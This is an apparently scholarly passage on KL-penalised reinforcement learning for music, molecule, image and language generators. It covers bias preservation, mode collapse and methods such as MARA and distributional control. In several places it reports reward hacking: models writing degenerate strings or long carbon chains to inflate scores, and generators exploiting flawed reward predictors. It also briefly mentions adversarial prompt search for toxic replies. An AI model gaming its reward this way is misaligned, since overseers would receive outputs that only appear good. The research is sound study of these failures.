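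### What the Bayesian reading takes for granted

Bayes' rule gives sensible conclusions only if the prior is sensible. A suitable prior here would give the probability that each output is what the designers want, but the reference model gives the probability that an output resembles its training data. When the data are biased, these probabilities can differ widely, and the evidence then has to correct the prior as well as refine it.

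Subtracting the maximum from any reward with a ceiling turns it into something that looks like a probability, but the event treated as evidence may correspond to nothing anyone could observe. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) shows that the update is literally Bayesian only when differences in reward, divided by β, equal differences in the log-probability of an actual event within the same probability model that supplies the prior. Otherwise, Ortega calls the result only "posterior-like".

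Someone who knew that a reward model was reliable on ordinary answers but erratic on strange ones would give less weight to its scores for the strange ones. The standard objective uses one β for all answers, so a score of 2 counts the same whether the answer is ordinary or strange. Korbak and colleagues' interpretation therefore gives a reason to keep a prior when the reward is doubtful, but it does not model how the reward goes wrong.

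The formula describes the model that perfect optimisation would produce. Fan notes that many widely used algorithms optimise approximations to the objective, and Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the target. Training also starts at the reference model and ends when engineers stop it. The resulting model need not match the tilted distribution for any value of β, so we cannot predict its behaviour from the formula alone. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

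### From control theory to text and images

The objective came to generative models from control theory, which studies how to steer systems such as robot arms while minimizing a penalty. In 2005, Kappen showed in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* that, for a certain class of systems disturbed by random noise, taking an exponential turns a difficult equation for the best control into a linear one, which is much easier to solve.

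Soon afterwards Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, found a similar simplification for systems that jump between separate states. Left alone, such a system moves from state $i$ to state $j$ with a fixed probability $p_0(j \mid i)$. A controller may change these probabilities, but it pays the KL divergence between the new ones and the old, on top of a cost for each state the system visits. The best controlled probabilities are

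$$p^*(j \mid i) \propto p_0(j \mid i)\,\exp(-v(j)),$$

where $v(j)$ is the lowest total cost to be expected from state $j$ onwards. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, called such tasks KL control problems. They wrote the entire cost as a single KL divergence from a target, the same step as in Dymetman's proof, and showed that Kappen's earlier method was a special case.

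Todorov's formula also shows how the tilted distribution assigns probabilities to each next token. If the state is the text so far and the reward comes only at the end, the best probability for a next token is proportional to its reference probability multiplied by the average of exp(reward/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish the text from there. If two tokens are equally likely under the reference model, the one that tends to lead to better endings therefore gets a higher probability. Next-token training on data does little to encourage a model to look ahead in this way.

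The justification for the penalty changed when KL control was extended from machines to text. In one example from Kappen, Gómez and Opper, a controller must restack a set of blocks. The uncontrolled system makes random legal moves and gives zero probability to physically impossible ones, such as taking a block from an empty position, so the controller has to stay within that system's range. When Jaques and colleagues applied KL control to melodies and molecules in 2017, a model trained on data replaced the uncontrolled system. Departing from that model breaks no physical law, so the penalty has to be justified by what the data contain and by how much the designers distrust their reward.

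Diffusion models use the same objective. Tang (2024) derives the same tilted distribution for them in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, with integrals in place of sums. The penalty is hard to compute because nobody can calculate the probability of a finished image exactly. Anil and colleagues describe a common substitute, which penalises the divergence between entire denoising paths, from pure noise to finished image. The divergence between paths is never smaller than the divergence between the finished images.

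The substitute can change the distribution of images the model produces. Reweighting entire paths by exp(reward/β) favours certain denoising steps and also the starting noise that tends to lead to high-scoring images. A model that always starts from ordinary noise cannot reproduce this preference for certain starting noise, so its images may not follow the tilted distribution. To correct this, Tang optimises the distribution of the starting noise along with the denoising steps.

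Anil and colleagues avoid the calculation by selecting high-scoring samples from the reference model and training on them in the usual way. They prove that this selection is equivalent to the KL-penalised objective with a reshaped reward. A version that trains only the earlier denoising steps improved Stable Diffusion 2 by 8.81% on a measure of how well images match their prompts.

The reshaping can change how much a wrong score matters. If the program draws two images and keeps the better one, the reshaped reward depends only on the fraction of the reference model's images that score lower. No image can then become more than twice as probable as it was under the reference model, however inflated its score is.

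## What did the first experiment on music and molecules show?

Natasha Jaques began this work in 2016 as an intern at Magenta, a Google team that trained neural networks to compose melodies. Magenta's *Tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016) describes the first version, which used only music. *Sequence Tutor* added molecules in 2017.

### The network and its frozen copy

Jaques and colleagues extracted single-line melodies from 30,000 songs and used them to train a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. The network predicted the next event in a melody from 38 possibilities, which were the notes plus codes for rests and held notes. It was right 92% of the time on melodies outside its training set, but when it composed on its own, 63.3% of its notes belonged to excessively long repetitions of a single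 note.

The team then trained one copy of this network further and froze another as the reference model. Whenever the first copy chose a note, the frozen copy supplied the log-probability of that note given the melody so far. The total reward for playing note *a* after melody *s* was

$$\log p_0(a \mid s) + \frac{r(s,a)}{c},$$

where $p_0$ is the frozen copy's probability and $r$ is the reward for following the written rules. Multiplying everything by *c* gives $r + c\log p_0$ without changing which behaviour scores best. So *c* plays the part of β, and a larger *c* gives the data more weight.

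The rules came mostly from a textbook on eighteenth-century counterpoint. A melody should stay in one key, begin and end on the key's home note (the tonic), and never repeat a note more than four times in a row. After a large leap it should move back the other way, and its highest and lowest notes should each occur only once. The program also rewarded motifs, meaning bars with at least three different notes, and gave more reward for repeating an earlier one. Jaques and colleagues did not regard these rules as complete, or even as necessary for good music.

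The rewards for different rules varied greatly in size. Each instance of excessive repetition carried a penalty of 100 points, while a unique highest or lowest note earned only 3 points, at the end of the melody. At *c* = 0.5, the team's preferred setting, these become −200 and 6. A repeated note would have to be $e^{200}$ times as probable as its alternative under the frozen copy to make up for the penalty, so the data had practically no influence on that rule. The strength of the anchor therefore depends on the size of each reward as well as on *c*.

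### Three ways to learn from the same reward

The team tried three algorithms. Each learns a value for every possible next note, which estimates the total reward that will follow from playing it. The training program adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between this value and a target, which combines the immediate reward with the values at the next step. The program multiplies later rewards by γ = 0.5 for each note of delay, so a reward eight notes away counts for only 0.4% of its size.

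| Algorithm | Target for the value of note *a* | How it chooses a note |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $\log p_0(a \mid s) + r/c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ | The note with the highest *Q* |
| Ψ-learning | $\log p_0(a \mid s) + r/c + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} e^{\Psi(s',a')}$ | At random, in proportion to $e^{\Psi}$ |
| G-learning | $r/c + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} p_0(a' \mid s')\,e^{G(s',a')}$ | At random, in proportion to $p_0\,e^{G}$ |

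Here *s'* is the melody after the new note and *a'* is a possible note to follow it.

Q-learning adds a bonus for notes that are likely under the frozen copy. It leaves out the KL penalty's other term, −log *p*, so its best policy always plays the same note in a given situation.

Ψ-learning (psi-learning) restores the missing term by replacing the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is higher when several good notes are available. If two next notes are possible, each with a value of 2, the maximum is 2 but the logarithm of the sum of exponentials is 2.69.

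G-learning has the same objective as Ψ-learning, but its network learns only what the rewards add, and the program multiplies the result by the frozen copy's probabilities when it chooses a note. Substituting Ψ = log $p_0$ + *G* turns one target into the other, so with perfect training the two methods would compose identically. Without the discount, both would sample whole melodies from the tilted distribution.

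### What happened to the melodies

Jaques and colleagues generated 100,000 melodies with each model and counted how often they followed the rules:

| | Data only | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repetitions | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
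| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Excessive repetition almost disappeared, and the share of notes in motifs rose more than tenfold. Every model followed the rule about the highest note less often, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to the small reward for following it. The steep discount probably contributed, since this reward came only at the end.

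Even in the best model, only about one note in 900 belonged to a repeated motif. This result is more disappointing, because the rule for repeating an earlier motif comes closest of all these rules to giving a melody a theme.

With G-learning, 28.7% of notes were out of key, against 0.6% with Ψ-learning. Since the two methods have the same optimum, this gap must come from training rather than from the objective. Jaques and colleagues describe the G melodies as energetic and chaotic. They suggest that the melodies repeat notes because G-learning mixes in the frozen copy's probabilities directly, and the frozen copy gives repeated notes a high probability.

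### The listening study

The table reports the same things that training rewarded, so it doesn't show whether the music improved. The team therefore recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them which of two melodies they preferred. This gave 192 ratings, with each model's melodies appearing in about half of the comparisons. Listeners preferred melodies from all three retrained models to those from the model trained only on data (p < 0.001), and preferred those from Q and Ψ to those from G.

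Listeners showed no significant preference between Q and Ψ, so the study detected no effect from the term that Q-learning leaves out. But that term is meant to preserve variety across many melodies, and someone comparing two melodies would be unlikely to notice a loss of variety.

The team also trained a model on the written rules alone, without the frozen copy's log-probabilities, but left it out of the listening study. The study therefore supports adding rules to a model trained on data. It did not directly test whether anchoring to the frozen copy makes the music more pleasant, because listeners did not compare the anchored models with the rules-only one.

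The evidence for the anchor comes from a different measurement. The frozen copy gave the notes of the rules-only model an average log-probability of −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 38. Because there were 38 possible events, Jaques and colleagues call this "essentially a random policy" relative to the data.

Notes chosen completely at random would almost certainly have scored much lower than the rules-only model's −3.65. They would average −3.64 only if the frozen copy gave all 38 events equal probability, and any unevenness would lower the score, because the average of several numbers' logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the numbers' average. The frozen copy usually predicts the next event correctly, so its probabilities are far from equal. The rules-only model had moved a long way from the data, but it had probably not lost everything it had learned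 from them.

All three anchored models had higher log-probabilities, as expected, since training rewarded this. Of the three, G-learning had the highest log-probabilities but scored lowest with listeners. Raising *c* could bring any of the models closer to the data, but the team thought the melodies sounded better at *c* = 0.5. Staying closer to the data therefore did not reliably make the music more pleasing, and the team had to choose *c* by ear.

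### Molecules and the carbon problem

For the second experiment, Jaques and colleagues wrote molecules as strings in SMILES notation, where "C" stands for carbon, "N" stands for nitrogen, and matching digits show where a ring closes. A network trained only on such strings produced a valid one 30.3% of the time.

The reward combined validity with three standard measures. The first, logP, measures how readily a molecule dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, rather than in water. The second estimates how easy the molecule is to synthesise, and the third, QED, scores from 0 to 1 how much it resembles a drug. The reward also penalised rings of more than six atoms.

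The network soon exploited this reward. It could repeatedly write just "N", or write long chains such as "CCCCC…", which have an unrealistically high logP. The team then penalised any string that was shorter than the shortest in the training data or had a longer run of carbons than any string there. The method therefore used the data in two ways, to train the frozen copy and to set limits in the written reward.

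With these penalties and *c* = 2.85, the team compared 100,000 samples from each model. The paper's text identifies the algorithm as Ψ-learning, but its results table labels the column Q.

| | Data only | Data and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| Mean logP | 2.07 | 4.21 |
| Mean drug-likeness (QED) | 0.678 | 0.417 |
| Mean penalty for difficult synthesis | −2.77 | −1.79 |
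| Mean penalty for large rings | −0.096 | −0.001 |

Drug-likeness fell by more than a third even though it was part of the reward, because the other terms outweighed it. Jaques and colleagues explain that the new model tended to generate simple molecules with many carbon atoms. Simple strings are more likely to be valid and tend to score well on logP and ease of synthesis, and carbon is very common in the data. Both the reward and the frozen copy therefore pushed the model toward these molecules.

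Training data can strongly favour carbon. Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a similar network on 1.5 million molecules from the public compound database ChEMBL. It gave a log-probability of −0.3 to starting a string with carbon and −5.0 to starting it with chlorine. A bonus based on log-probability would therefore favour carbon over chlorine by 4.7 points before the score included any chemistry. Such a bonus discourages an exploit only if the reference model gives that exploit a low probability, and it may not do so for a string made mostly of carbon.

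Jaques and colleagues presented the molecules as a proof of concept and suggested a higher reward for drug-likeness. Olivecrona and colleagues, at the drug company AstraZeneca, pointed out that the method needed handwritten penalties and could still lead to unrealistically simple molecules.

### A comparison with the anchor removed

Olivecrona and colleagues also ran the kind of comparison that the listening study lacked. They started several models from the same data-trained network and gave them the same easy task of writing valid molecules without sulphur. A string scored 1 if it was valid and had no sulphur, 0 if it was invalid and −1 if it contained sulphur. One model learned from the score alone, and another learned from the score plus the reference model's log-probability, much as in the Q-learning version of *Sequence Tutor*.

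Their own method gives every string *x* a target log-probability,

$$\log P_{\text{target}}(x) = \log p_0(x) + \sigma S(x),$$

where *S* is the score and σ sets its weight. The training program samples strings from the model and reduces the squared gap between this target and the model's own log-probability. If we hold the sampled strings fixed, the average update points in the same direction as it would under a reverse KL penalty with β = 1/σ. This method therefore has the complete anchor, including the term that Q-learning lacks.

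| | Valid | Without sulphur | Molecular weight | Rotatable bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 94% | 66% | 371 | 5.4 |
| Score only | 98% | 98% | 585 | 30.0 |
| Score plus log-probability | 98% | 92% | 232 | 2.8 |
| Full anchor | 95% | 98% | 367 | 5.4 |

The model trained on the score alone generated mostly long chains of carbon, which are valid and contain no sulphur. Adding the log-probability stopped this, but the model then converged on small, simple molecules because its objective favours the single string with the highest sum of score and log-probability. The fully anchored model avoided sulphur just as often as the score-only model, and its molecules had nearly the same average weight and flexibility as those of the data-trained network.

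These figures allow a rough check of the theory. At σ = 2, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds that a molecule is sulphur-free by $e^4 \approx 55$, which would raise the sulphur-free share from 66% to about 99%. The trained model reached 98%. The same calculation predicts that nearly 99% of its strings would be valid, but only 95% were, so training had not fully reached its target.

In a second test, the score measured similarity to celecoxib, a painkiller. The team removed celecoxib and about 1,800 similar molecules from the data, which lowered its log-probability under the reference model from −12.7 to −19.2. The new model still found it, although training took longer. It wrote celecoxib about a third of the time and a close relative, celecoxib without one methyl group, another third. With σ = 15, the arithmetic explains the tie:

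| | Log-probability under the reference model | Score × 15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib | −19.2 | 15.0 | −4.2 |
| Close relative | −15.2 | 11.1 | −4.1 |

The relative's higher probability under the reference model almost exactly made up for its lower score.

The sulphur task gives the clearest early evidence that the anchor is useful, because it compares models with and without the anchor. But the measure of success was resemblance to the data-trained network. Nobody asked chemists which molecules they would rather make, just as nobody had asked listeners about the rules-only melodies.

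### How molecular generators are anchored now

Olivecrona and colleagues' method grew into REINVENT, software that researchers still use. *On the Selectivity of Generative Models in Structure-Based Drug Design* (2026) gives the same formula for its target and describes its purpose as keeping the model "anchored to drug-like chemical space".

Other groups use different anchors. *Graph Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined a KL penalty with continued likelihood training on the original molecules. On its hardest target, activity against the protein GSK3β, this restricted the model so much that it failed to produce high-scoring molecules. Repeatedly training the model on its own best samples worked better. *PairIT* (2026) improves a given molecule and penalises moving too far from it. Without that penalty, the model collapsed onto molecules that the property-prediction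 program wrongly scored highly.

Removing the KL penalty does not always cause a collapse. *OLEDLM* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) designed molecules for light-emitting displays, using a reward that penalised invalid strings. With no KL penalty, 98.8% of the strings were valid and 84.2% of the valid molecules were unique. With the KL penalty at β = 1, these figures were 96.4% and 95.7%, and the errors in the predicted properties hardly changed. In this case the KL penalty mostly preserved variety, and the reward's penalty for invalid strings could maintain validity.

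Carbon chains are also still a problem. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes generators that attach long, flexible chains to a molecule because they create more contacts with the target protein, which inflates a simulated measure of binding.

Medina and Janet (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, measured how far a reward can mislead a generator that is anchored to a frozen reference model. They used the current version of REINVENT, with a reference model trained on ChEMBL, to design molecules that block EGFR, a protein that is a common drug target. The reward came mainly from a model trained on only 800 molecules to predict activity. To check its predictions, they trained a second model of the same type on 36,220 molecules and treated its predictions as the truth, although this model is still a proxy, if a stronger one, and not a laboratory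 test.

During training, the reward model's predictions of activity rose sharply, but the second model's estimates did not rise with them. On average, the reward model overestimated activity by about 0.9 units on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a tenfold difference in potency. Only about half of the apparent successes were also successes by the second model's estimate.

The anchor could not prevent this, because a molecule can resemble those in ChEMBL and still be unlike any of the 800 used to train the reward model. Medina and Janet therefore used the reward model's uncertainty estimates to make the generator learn less from molecules with uncertain scores. The share of real successes rose from 0.5 to 0.75, and their number nearly doubled. Adding uncertainty to the score as another objective made little difference in this test. Medina and Janet suggest that adding it distorts the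 score, since uncertainty describes the prediction rather than the molecule.

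## Does a model kept close to its data also keep the data's bias?

It does. Jaques and colleagues brought in a written reward partly because data can be biased, but the anchor that restrains the reward also preserves any bias the reward does not correct. The earlier formula for the ratio of two outputs' probabilities gives the exact size of the effect. In logarithms, it is

$$\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p^*(y)} = \log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_0(y)} + \frac{r(x)-r(y)}{\beta}$$

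Two outputs with equal rewards keep their reference ratio at every β, so weakening the penalty does nothing to change it.

Suppose a model writes stories about surgeons. Of the reference model's stories, 45% are readable and have a male surgeon, 5% are readable and have a female surgeon, and 50% are unreadable. The reward is 1 for a readable story and 0 for an unreadable one.

| | Male surgeon | Female surgeon | Unreadable | Male to female |
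|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 5% | 50% | 9 to 1 |
| β = 1 | 66% | 7% | 27% | 9 to 1 |
| β = 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0.005% | 9 to 1 |

Training removes the unreadable stories, and the share of stories with a female surgeon doubles. Someone who tracked only that share would think the bias had decreased, although the imbalance among readable stories has not changed.

To make the two kinds of story equally likely, the reward needs a bonus of β ln 9 for stories with a female surgeon, which is about 0.22 at β = 0.1 and 2.2 at β = 1. At β = 1, the bonus is larger than the reward for readability, so an unreadable story that received it would outscore a readable one about a man. At β = 0.1, a small error in the bonus has a large effect. A designer who set it at 0.44 would reverse the original 9 to 1 ratio, making stories with a female surgeon nine times as common as those with a male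 one.

Bias usually concerns whole groups of outputs whose scores vary. For groups *A* and *B*, adding up the tilted probabilities gives

$$\frac{P^*(A)}{P^*(B)} = \frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)} \times \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{A}\, e^{r/\beta}}{\operatorname{mean}_{B}\, e^{r/\beta}},$$

where each mean runs over the reference model's outputs in that group. A reward that treats two groups equally on average can therefore still shift their shares. If every readable story about a man scores 1, while half of those about women score 0 and half score 2, the averages match, but the ratio falls from 9 to 1 to about 5.8 to 1 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it becomes more than 1,200 to 1 in favour of women, because only the top-scoring stories still count.

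### Small differences in reward

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the ratio as their main tool in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They conclude that the best possible solution to the usual objective often isn't diverse, even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation.

One reason is that the ratio between two outputs' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the one with the higher reward becomes $e^{100}$ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. No learned reward model is accurate enough for a gap of 0.1 to justify so large a preference.

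The other reason is that verifiable rewards usually give every right answer the same score, so the model keeps its original ratio of probabilities between right answers. A ratio of 9 to 1 skews the output without collapsing it. But long texts can easily differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, and then the less likely of two correct answers practically never appears.

When the rarer of two outputs has the higher reward, the reward and the reference probability favour different outputs, and one value of β makes the two equally likely. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues set up two good regions with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. The formula predicts equal probabilities at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132, and in the trained models the more probable region changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. With three or more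 good regions, generally no single β makes them all equally likely.

### Why the forward KL does not fix the ratio

A flexible model can match both peaks of a two-peaked target under either the reverse or the forward KL divergence. Textbooks call the reverse KL "mode seeking" and the forward KL "mass covering", which suggests that a forward penalty would protect rare outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues trace this intuition to cases where the model is too simple for its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks.

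A forward KL penalty combined with a reward also has a different optimum from the tilted distribution:

$$p(x) = \frac{\beta\,p_0(x)}{\Lambda - r(x)}$$

Here Λ is a number larger than every reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula assumes that the reference model can already produce some of the highest-scoring outputs. If two outputs have equal rewards, their denominators are equal, so the ratio of their probabilities is again the same as in the reference model, and the stories about surgeons stay at 9 to 1.

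Levelling a 9-to-1 split takes a reward bonus of 1.6β with the forward KL penalty, compared with 2.2β with the reverse. If two outputs start equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the forward penalty makes the better one about 200 times as likely as the other, rather than about 10⁴³ times, but this still leaves the other with only 0.5% of the probability. Switching to the forward KL therefore reduces the sensitivity to small reward differences, but it does not correct bias among equally rewarded outputs.

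### Changing the reward to level good outputs

GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA, which computes the levelling bonus automatically. The designer picks a threshold above which an output counts as good. In each batch of samples, the program finds the good output *z* that the reference model considers most likely, and gives every good output *y* the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\big(\log p_0(z) - \log p_0(y)\big)$$

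Outputs below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. Substituting the modified reward for good outputs into the tilted distribution cancels $p_0(y)$, so every good output gets the same probability as *z*. With a reverse KL penalty, giving every good output the reward of *z* and replacing $p_0(y)$ with $p_0(z)$ in the penalty has the same result. Under MARA, the relative probabilities of good outputs therefore no longer depend on $p_0$, while other outputs are still weighted by it.

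How safe this is depends on the threshold. In the earlier medical example, the reward model gives 2 to a detailed answer with an invented dosage and 1 to a correct but incomplete one. At β = 0.25, the ordinary objective gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.91. MARA with a threshold of 1 gives each answer about 0.49, because differences in score above the threshold have no effect. But if a bizarre output that is a million times rarer than *z* under the reference model wrongly gets the same score as *z*, MARA makes it as likely as *z*, whereas the ordinary objective would leave it a million times rarer.

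MARA also makes individual outputs equally likely, not kinds of output. If 900 good stories have a male surgeon and 100 have a female one, giving all 1,000 the same probability still produces a 9 to 1 ratio of male to female surgeons.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a language model with three billion parameters, which they asked to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. With the ordinary penalty, across several values of β, all but one run ended up giving only one of the numbers. Many of the MARA runs gave both numbers almost equally often and still learned the format.

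The ordinary runs mostly settled on 1, which the reference model favoured. This effect is stronger than the formula predicts, because with equal rewards the optimum keeps the reference model's split between 1 and 2. A run that settles on 2 cannot be at the optimum either, so some of this loss of variety must come from the training process.

The second test used open-ended chat and a learned reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues compared MARA with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, and scored answers to new prompts with a different reward model. They also estimated how many of ten answers to the same prompt were really distinct.

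| | Training reward | Reward from the other model | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.8 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.6 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.4 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.3 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The forward version did best on both new measures. The reverse version's lead in distinct answers is smaller than the standard errors (about 0.24 for each figure), and it scored slightly below RLOO on a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning.

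For molecules, the team replaced the reward in REINVENT, the software that grew out of Olivecrona and colleagues' method. Each run could score 10,000 molecules, and the team counted the unique ones that passed a threshold for predicted binding, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. With the new reward, the count rose from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task with a threshold of 0.80, and from 5,433 to 5,635 on a harder task that allowed only one type of chemical reaction.

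These gains are small and depend on σ, the weight of the score. The figures above are for σ = 128. Across two tasks, two thresholds and three values of σ, MARA found more molecules in nine of twelve comparisons. The three in which it found fewer were all among the four at σ = 256. On the harder task with the stricter threshold of 0.85, ordinary REINVENT at σ = 256 had the highest count, 1,488. A broader measure of structural variety hardly changed. The molecular results show that levelling does no great harm to the search, but the evidence that it improves variety comes mainly from the language models.

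Later proposals change other parts of the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by the probability that the model gives it, to make outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. Two equally good outcomes would then be equally common, and the KL penalty would only have to keep the model near its reference. *SAGE* keeps the usual penalty but reshapes the reference distribution where several continuations look plausible, to encourage the less common ones. Its stated reason for keeping the penalty is that models without one can exploit flaws in the reward.

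### Setting proportions for the whole distribution

All these methods score or reweight outputs one at a time. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) presents a method in which the designer instead specifies a property that a program can detect, such as whether a biography is about a woman, and the share of outputs that should have it. Among all distributions with that share, the method aims for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model.

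The solution has a familiar form:

$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{\lambda\,\phi(x)},$$

where φ is 1 if the output has the property and 0 otherwise. This is a tilted distribution with a reward of λ for each biography of a woman and β = 1. The difference is that nobody has to guess the reward. The program samples from the reference model, reweights the samples by $e^{\lambda\phi}$, and adjusts λ until the weighted share matches the target. Several properties can have their own λ at the same time.

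Khalifa and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model, further trained on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. Reaching 50% requires multiplying the odds that a biography is about a woman by 0.926/0.074 ≈ 12.5, so λ is about 2.5. Sampling from the target distribution is equivalent to tossing a fair coin to choose a woman or a man, then drawing from the reference model's biographies of that group. With rejection sampling, each biography of a woman would take more than 13 draws on average.

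To avoid repeating that work at every use, the team trained a new model to approximate the target. They draw texts from an existing model, weight each by how much more likely it is under the target than under that model, and train the new model to maximize the weighted likelihood of the texts. Whenever the new model approximates the target better than the model supplying the texts, it replaces that model as the source.

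| Constraint | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | about 36% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | about 20% |
| Art | about 10% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The team trained one model for the constraint on women and another for the four professions together. The final share of women is 35.6% in the paper's text and 36.7% in its results table. By either figure, training multiplied the odds of a woman by about 7, short of the 12.5 needed to reach the target. The formula meets the target exactly, so the shortfall comes from the second step, in which a network learns the target from weighted samples. The gap was widest for science, the rarest property before training.

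*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) made that step less noisy by subtracting a baseline from the weights, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. In one test, the target was a model that uses the word "amazing" in every text. With batches of 256 samples, the model trained with the baseline used the word in half of its texts after about a million samples, while the one trained without it never reached half.

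*Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) extended the approach to image and protein generators and to models with up to nine billion parameters. The first of its two methods computes the λ values, then trains on them as an ordinary reward with a KL penalty. The second skips this calculation and penalises the squared gap between the actual and desired shares. In simulations, the second method worked with as many as 1,000 constraints, whereas the first could not compute the λ values for more than about 30.

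### Labelling text by quality

Another way to keep the data without copying their faults is to label the faulty parts. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) does this during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from raw text. A classifier scores each sentence for toxicity (rude or abusive content), and the program puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of the sentence based on its score. The model learns from all the text, including the markers. To generate text, the program supplies the "good" marker and the model continues from there.

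The team trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of varied text and scored 4,096 samples from each for toxicity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with markers. The model trained with markers was also slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage.

Removing bad documents from the data also reduced toxicity. But on two other tasks, avoiding personal information and writing tidy Python code, it moved the model further from a stronger reference model (GPT-3 or its coding version) than any other method did. Adding the markers late was less effective than using them throughout. On the personal-information task, the average penalty was 0.0013 with markers from the start, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half of training, and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth.

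The protection was incomplete. When another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that provoke toxic replies, every model's toxicity score kept rising, although the marked model's score stayed well below the ordinary model's.

Bayes' rule shows what the markers do to proportions. The model's distribution after a "good" marker is

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) \propto p(x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x)$$

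If the classifier is equally likely to call two sentences good, their relative frequency stays the same. Markers for toxicity can therefore remove insults from text about surgeons but still leave nine male surgeons for every female one. If the classifier wrongly flags harmless text about one group more often than harmless text about others, that group's share of the text also falls.

Researchers have since varied both the labels and their source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) begins each training document with the web address of its source. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address then makes the model's output less toxic, without any toxicity labels. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning tag throughout unsafe passages, then steers generation away from continuations that make the tag likely. *Introspective X Training* (2026) uses one of five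 quality grades as the label, or a written critique that explains the grade.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the two markers with 844 semantic features, each of which a user can request or rule out. They also moved the features out of the text, because a model that infers from the text what kind of document it is continuing can be misled by whoever wrote that text. A few sentences in the style of a web forum may be enough to make it continue in that style. In their three-billion-parameter model, a separate network processes the requested features, and the text cannot alter that network's output. The model resisted adversarial prompts better than two ordinary models of similar size, though one of those, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained on more than twenty times as much text.

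Labels like these could also set proportions if a program requested a female surgeon in half of its prompts and a male surgeon in the other half. The model would then not have to learn the right split, but somebody would still have to choose it.

### Who decides the proportions?

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues argue that a reward calculated for one text at a time cannot define a constraint such as "half of the texts mention women". Smith and colleagues turn such constraints into rewards. Both are right, because a bonus for each text about a woman produces a definite share only with a particular reference model and a particular β. The bonus of 2.5 that raises 7.4% to 50% at β = 1 would raise 15% to 69%. Without a KL penalty, even the smallest bonus would make it optimal to write only about women. Someone who reads the reward later therefore cannot tell from the bonus alone what share was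 intended, and the bonus is no longer correct once the reference model is replaced.

Stating a target at least makes the choice visible, and either target is possible. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains the same seven-billion-parameter model towards either real American gender shares or an even split. Its method reduced the average error from 0.130 to 0.086 for the real shares and from 0.306 to 0.061 for the even split. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, had an error of 0.500 on the even split, as one would expect from a model that always gives the same gender.

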